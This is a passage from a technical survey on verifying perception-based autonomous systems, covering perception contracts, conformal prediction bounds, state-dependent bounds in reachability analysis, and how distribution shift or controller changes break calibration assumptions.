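It could also be as low as 0.1%, if all the failures occur in the same 0.1% of runs. Without knowing how errors depend on each other, an engineer can rely only on the 23.8%.

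A contract's precision also applies only to single frames. If it is 90% and frames are independent, a three-second run of 30 steps has only a 4% chance of conforming at every step. The car may still stay safe in the other runs, but the proof doesn't cover them. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of system safety because they drew their test images evenly from each cell and from the simulated conditions, and a real drive may contain a different mix.

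The Markov chain does give a probability for the whole run, but it assumes that errors at successive steps are independent given the true class. Mitra and colleagues also describe a later method that uses no probabilities and works with whole sequences. It allows the network to report anything, then computes which sequences of reports keep the aircraft safe. Because this condition depends only on the reports, not the true state, a monitor can check it while the aircraft is moving.

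### Conformal prediction

Another way to reach a statement about whole runs is to make the run the unit of data. Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound for the next one. Suppose engineers record nine runs and note the largest perception error in each:

0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.32 m

If a tenth run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It exceeds 0.24 m, the eighth value, only if it ranks ninth or tenth. So the error stays within 0.24 m throughout the tenth run with probability at least 80%.

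In general, a bound that holds with probability 1 − α is the value at place

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

among N sorted errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% in the example this is the ninth value, 0.32 m. For 95% it would be the tenth, which doesn't exist, and the bound is infinite. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs.

The rule requires exchangeability, which means that any order of the ten runs would have been equally likely. Separate runs from the same source satisfy this, but frames within one run don't, because each frame depends on the one before. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the smoothness of the perception map.

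Bounding each step separately and adding up the failure probabilities would take far more data. For a 95% guarantee over all 238 steps, each step could fail with probability at most 0.05/238, and the rule would need at least 4,759 runs to give a finite bound.

The 80% in the example is also an average over the possible sets of nine runs, so an unlucky set can give a bound that holds less often. To guard against this, engineers can set the bound at a higher percentile than the coverage they need. With 1,500 runs, a standard correction sets it at the 98.9th percentile of the sample, which gives 99% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of new runs.

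### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound on perception error for a whole run must cover the largest error in that run. If the error reaches 0.3 m in a corner but stays under 0.05 m on the straights, a single bound adds 0.3 m of uncertainty everywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes a separate bound for each region of the state space.

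The method divides the state space into boxes S₁ to S_M and splits the allowed failure probability α among them, so that α₁ + … + α_M = α. For each run that enters box Sᵢ, it records the largest error while the state is in that box. The conformal rule then gives a bound ηᵢ that fails in at most a fraction αᵢ of runs. By the union bound, all the bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. The union bound sums over boxes instead of time steps, so the number of terms doesn't grow with the duration of the run.

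A genetic algorithm chooses where to cut. It starts from 1,000 random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, combines and alters these to make new ones, and repeats this 100 times. A set scores well if its bounds are small where runs spend the most time, especially early on, because early errors have longer to build up. In one version, the algorithm also chooses the shares αᵢ, so it can assign more of the failure chance to a difficult box, where tolerating a few more failures lowers the bound a lot. The researchers choose the cuts on one set of runs and compute the final bounds on another, because otherwise the cuts would fit noise in the calibration data and the bounds would be too low for new runs.

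The bounds then enter an ordinary reachability analysis in Verisig:

1. Find which boxes the present reachable set touches.
2. For each one, take the exact value that the network should estimate and add the interval [−ηᵢ, ηᵢ].
3. Compute the resulting actions and next states, and continue separately for each box.

Any run whose errors are within the bounds stays inside the computed sets, so at least 95% of runs stay inside them when α is 0.05. As with the conformal bounds for world models, the 95% applies to starts drawn at random from the whole starting set, not to each individual start.

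Item 3 makes the analysis branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. When the number exceeds a chosen limit, the program groups branches whose sets have nearby centres and replaces each group with one set that encloses all of the group's sets.

### A car on a hill and a racing car

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, with 4,000 runs each, half of them reserved for testing. They compared it with a method that Cleaveland and others published in 2024, whose bounds depend on time instead of state. That method also treats each run as a whole, and adjusts the relative size of the bounds at different steps to tighten them.

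The underpowered car on a hill runs for 90 steps, and a network estimates its position from 400 × 600 grey images. The one-tenth-scale racing car rounds a corner in 50 steps. A network processes its 21 lidar rays, a particle filter smooths the network's output over time, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. The table compares the smallest reachable sets from each method.

| System | Bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Proven distance from walls | Test runs within the bounds | Hours |
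|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 7 regions | 4.360 | – | 95.2% | 256 |
| Car on a hill | By time | 5.508 | – | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | By time | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 196 |

For the car on the hill, region-based bounds gave sets 21% smaller than time-based bounds did, but the analysis took five times as long. With only two or three regions, the best time-based bounds gave smaller sets. For the racing car, the sets differed in size by only 0.5%, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of significantly smaller sets in both studies. The proven distance from the walls was a centimetre greater. The region-based bounds covered more test runs than the required 95%, probably because the union bound is conservative, so it may be possible to tighten them.

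Merging branches saved time on the racing car and reduced the proven distance only slightly until the limit on the number of branches became very low. With at most 50 branches, the analysis took 74 hours and proved a distance of 19.92 cm. With at most 25, it took 49 hours, but the distance fell to 8.99 cm.

### From an estimate back to the true state

A contract lists the estimates that may occur at a given true state. A running system has the opposite problem, because it knows the estimate and not the state. Turning the contract round gives the set of true states that could lie behind an estimate:

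E⁻¹(x̂) = { x : x̂ is in E(x) }

If perception conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set.

Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, learn such a set directly from pairs of estimates and true states. They assume neither that perception is smooth nor that it is invertible, so two different states may give the same estimate. Their model is

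x = x̂ + r(x̂) + w

where r is the typical correction at that estimate and w is random noise whose size also depends on the estimate. They fit both with Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that also reports how uncertain it is between data points. The result is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 95%.

They then train a controller together with a barrier function, so that the barrier condition holds for every state in the ellipsoid. If the condition fails at some estimate because the ellipsoid is too large, the program collects more images near that estimate and tries again. In a simulated lane-keeping task, 61% of runs from critical starts left the lane when the controller treated the estimate as the true state. The new controllers were much safer, and targeting the images this way required fewer samples than spreading them evenly.

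The method still assumes some continuity, because a Gaussian process with the usual settings expects r to change gradually. When distant states share an estimate, the ellipsoid has to cover both. For two places 10 m apart in a bare corridor, seen equally often, it would be almost 20 m long, and perhaps no action would be safe throughout it. Training also checks the barrier condition only at sampled states. Sun and colleagues caution that the 95% applies to each state on its own, and that a guarantee for whole runs needs further theory. If misses were independent, a run would more likely than not contain one within 14 estimates.

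*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the inverse set to correct the estimate before it reaches an existing controller. A program ranks the possible states by risk and passes the riskiest one to the controller as the corrected estimate. If the car ahead could be anywhere between 18 and 35 m away, the controller receives 18 m. Mitra and colleagues had mentioned this use in their 2025 survey.

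By their theorem, the corrected system stays safe if perception conforms and if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. Braking for the car ahead usually meets the second condition, but steering may not. If the car being steered could be 1.5 m to the right of the lane's centre or 1.4 m to the left, the riskiest state is the one on the right. A hard left turn may be safe there, but it is dangerous if the car is really on the left.

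Miao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated cruise-control and lane-keeping system, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the 9 in clear weather were safe, and the correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Completing the route took 2.8% longer on average. In the remaining 12, they found moments when the true state lay outside the computed set. They had learned that set from 5,000 pairs, and on new data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The weak point was therefore conformance, which the theorem assumes.

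### Deployment must resemble the calibration data

All these methods assume that the system meets the same mix of states and conditions in operation as it did when engineers collected the data. This assumption replaces those of smoothness, nearness to training data, an accurate sensor model and a known map. Mitra and colleagues stress that the data behind a confusion matrix must reflect the operating conditions, and that guarantees from such data apply only within a narrow range of use.

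The repainted centreline shows how the assumption fails. The largest error might be under 0.3 m in every calibration run with the old paint, but it is about 1 m in every run with the new paint, and the calculation does not reveal the change.

A change in the mix of conditions can make the bound fail even if no individual condition is new. Suppose 3% of the calibration runs took place at dusk and had huge errors. A 95% bound can be smaller than all of those errors and still be correct for the calibration mix. If every run on a later evening takes place at dusk, the bound may fail on all of them.

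Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images in their hill study as a distribution shift. The network had never trained on blur, so the experiment tests whether the method can handle a poor perception map. But the calibration and test runs contained the same blur, so it doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

### Changing the controller

A new controller can break the assumption even if the surroundings stay the same, because it takes the system to different states. The perception map in the earlier example is exact except between 7.9 and 8.1 m from the centreline, where it returns zero. If the old controller kept the aircraft within 5 m of the line, every calibration run had zero error, so the bound is also zero. If a new controller steers the aircraft 8 m from the line to pass a parked vehicle, the error there is about 8 m. Geng and colleagues therefore collect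 their data with the same controller that they verify.

Using the bound to design the controller is therefore circular, because the bound changes the controller, the controller changes the data, and the new data change the bound. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies the same circularity for a car driving among pedestrians. There, the uncertain quantity is how far a pedestrian strays from a predicted path, which changes with the car's policy because pedestrians react to the car.

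They plan in episodes. The car executes one plan many times, and conformal prediction gives a radius r that contains the pedestrian's deviation with the required probability. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the radius to at least

r + βD

where D is the largest change in any action, and β limits how far a unit change can move the pedestrian. If r is 0.8 m, β is 2 and D is 0.1, the new radius is 1.0 m. After driving with the new plan, they collect new data and recalibrate. The new plan itself depends on the new radius, so they also derive conditions under which the plans and radii settle down.

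The theorem needs a safe radius for the first plan, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume they have. Each recalibration has a small chance of producing a bad radius. If that chance is 1% per episode, the union bound allows up to a 20% chance of at least one bad radius over 20 episodes. β exists because the researchers also assume that the pedestrian's response has a Lipschitz constant.

The same idea would extend a perception bound from one controller to another only under a similar assumption. If the new controller moves the state by at most ρ at each step, under the same conditions, and the perception error has Lipschitz constant L, the old bound grows by at most Lρ. Engineers would have to find L, which sampling can underestimate. In the parked-vehicle example, the error jumps at 7.9 m, so L is infinite and no finite margin makes the old bound safe for the new controller.
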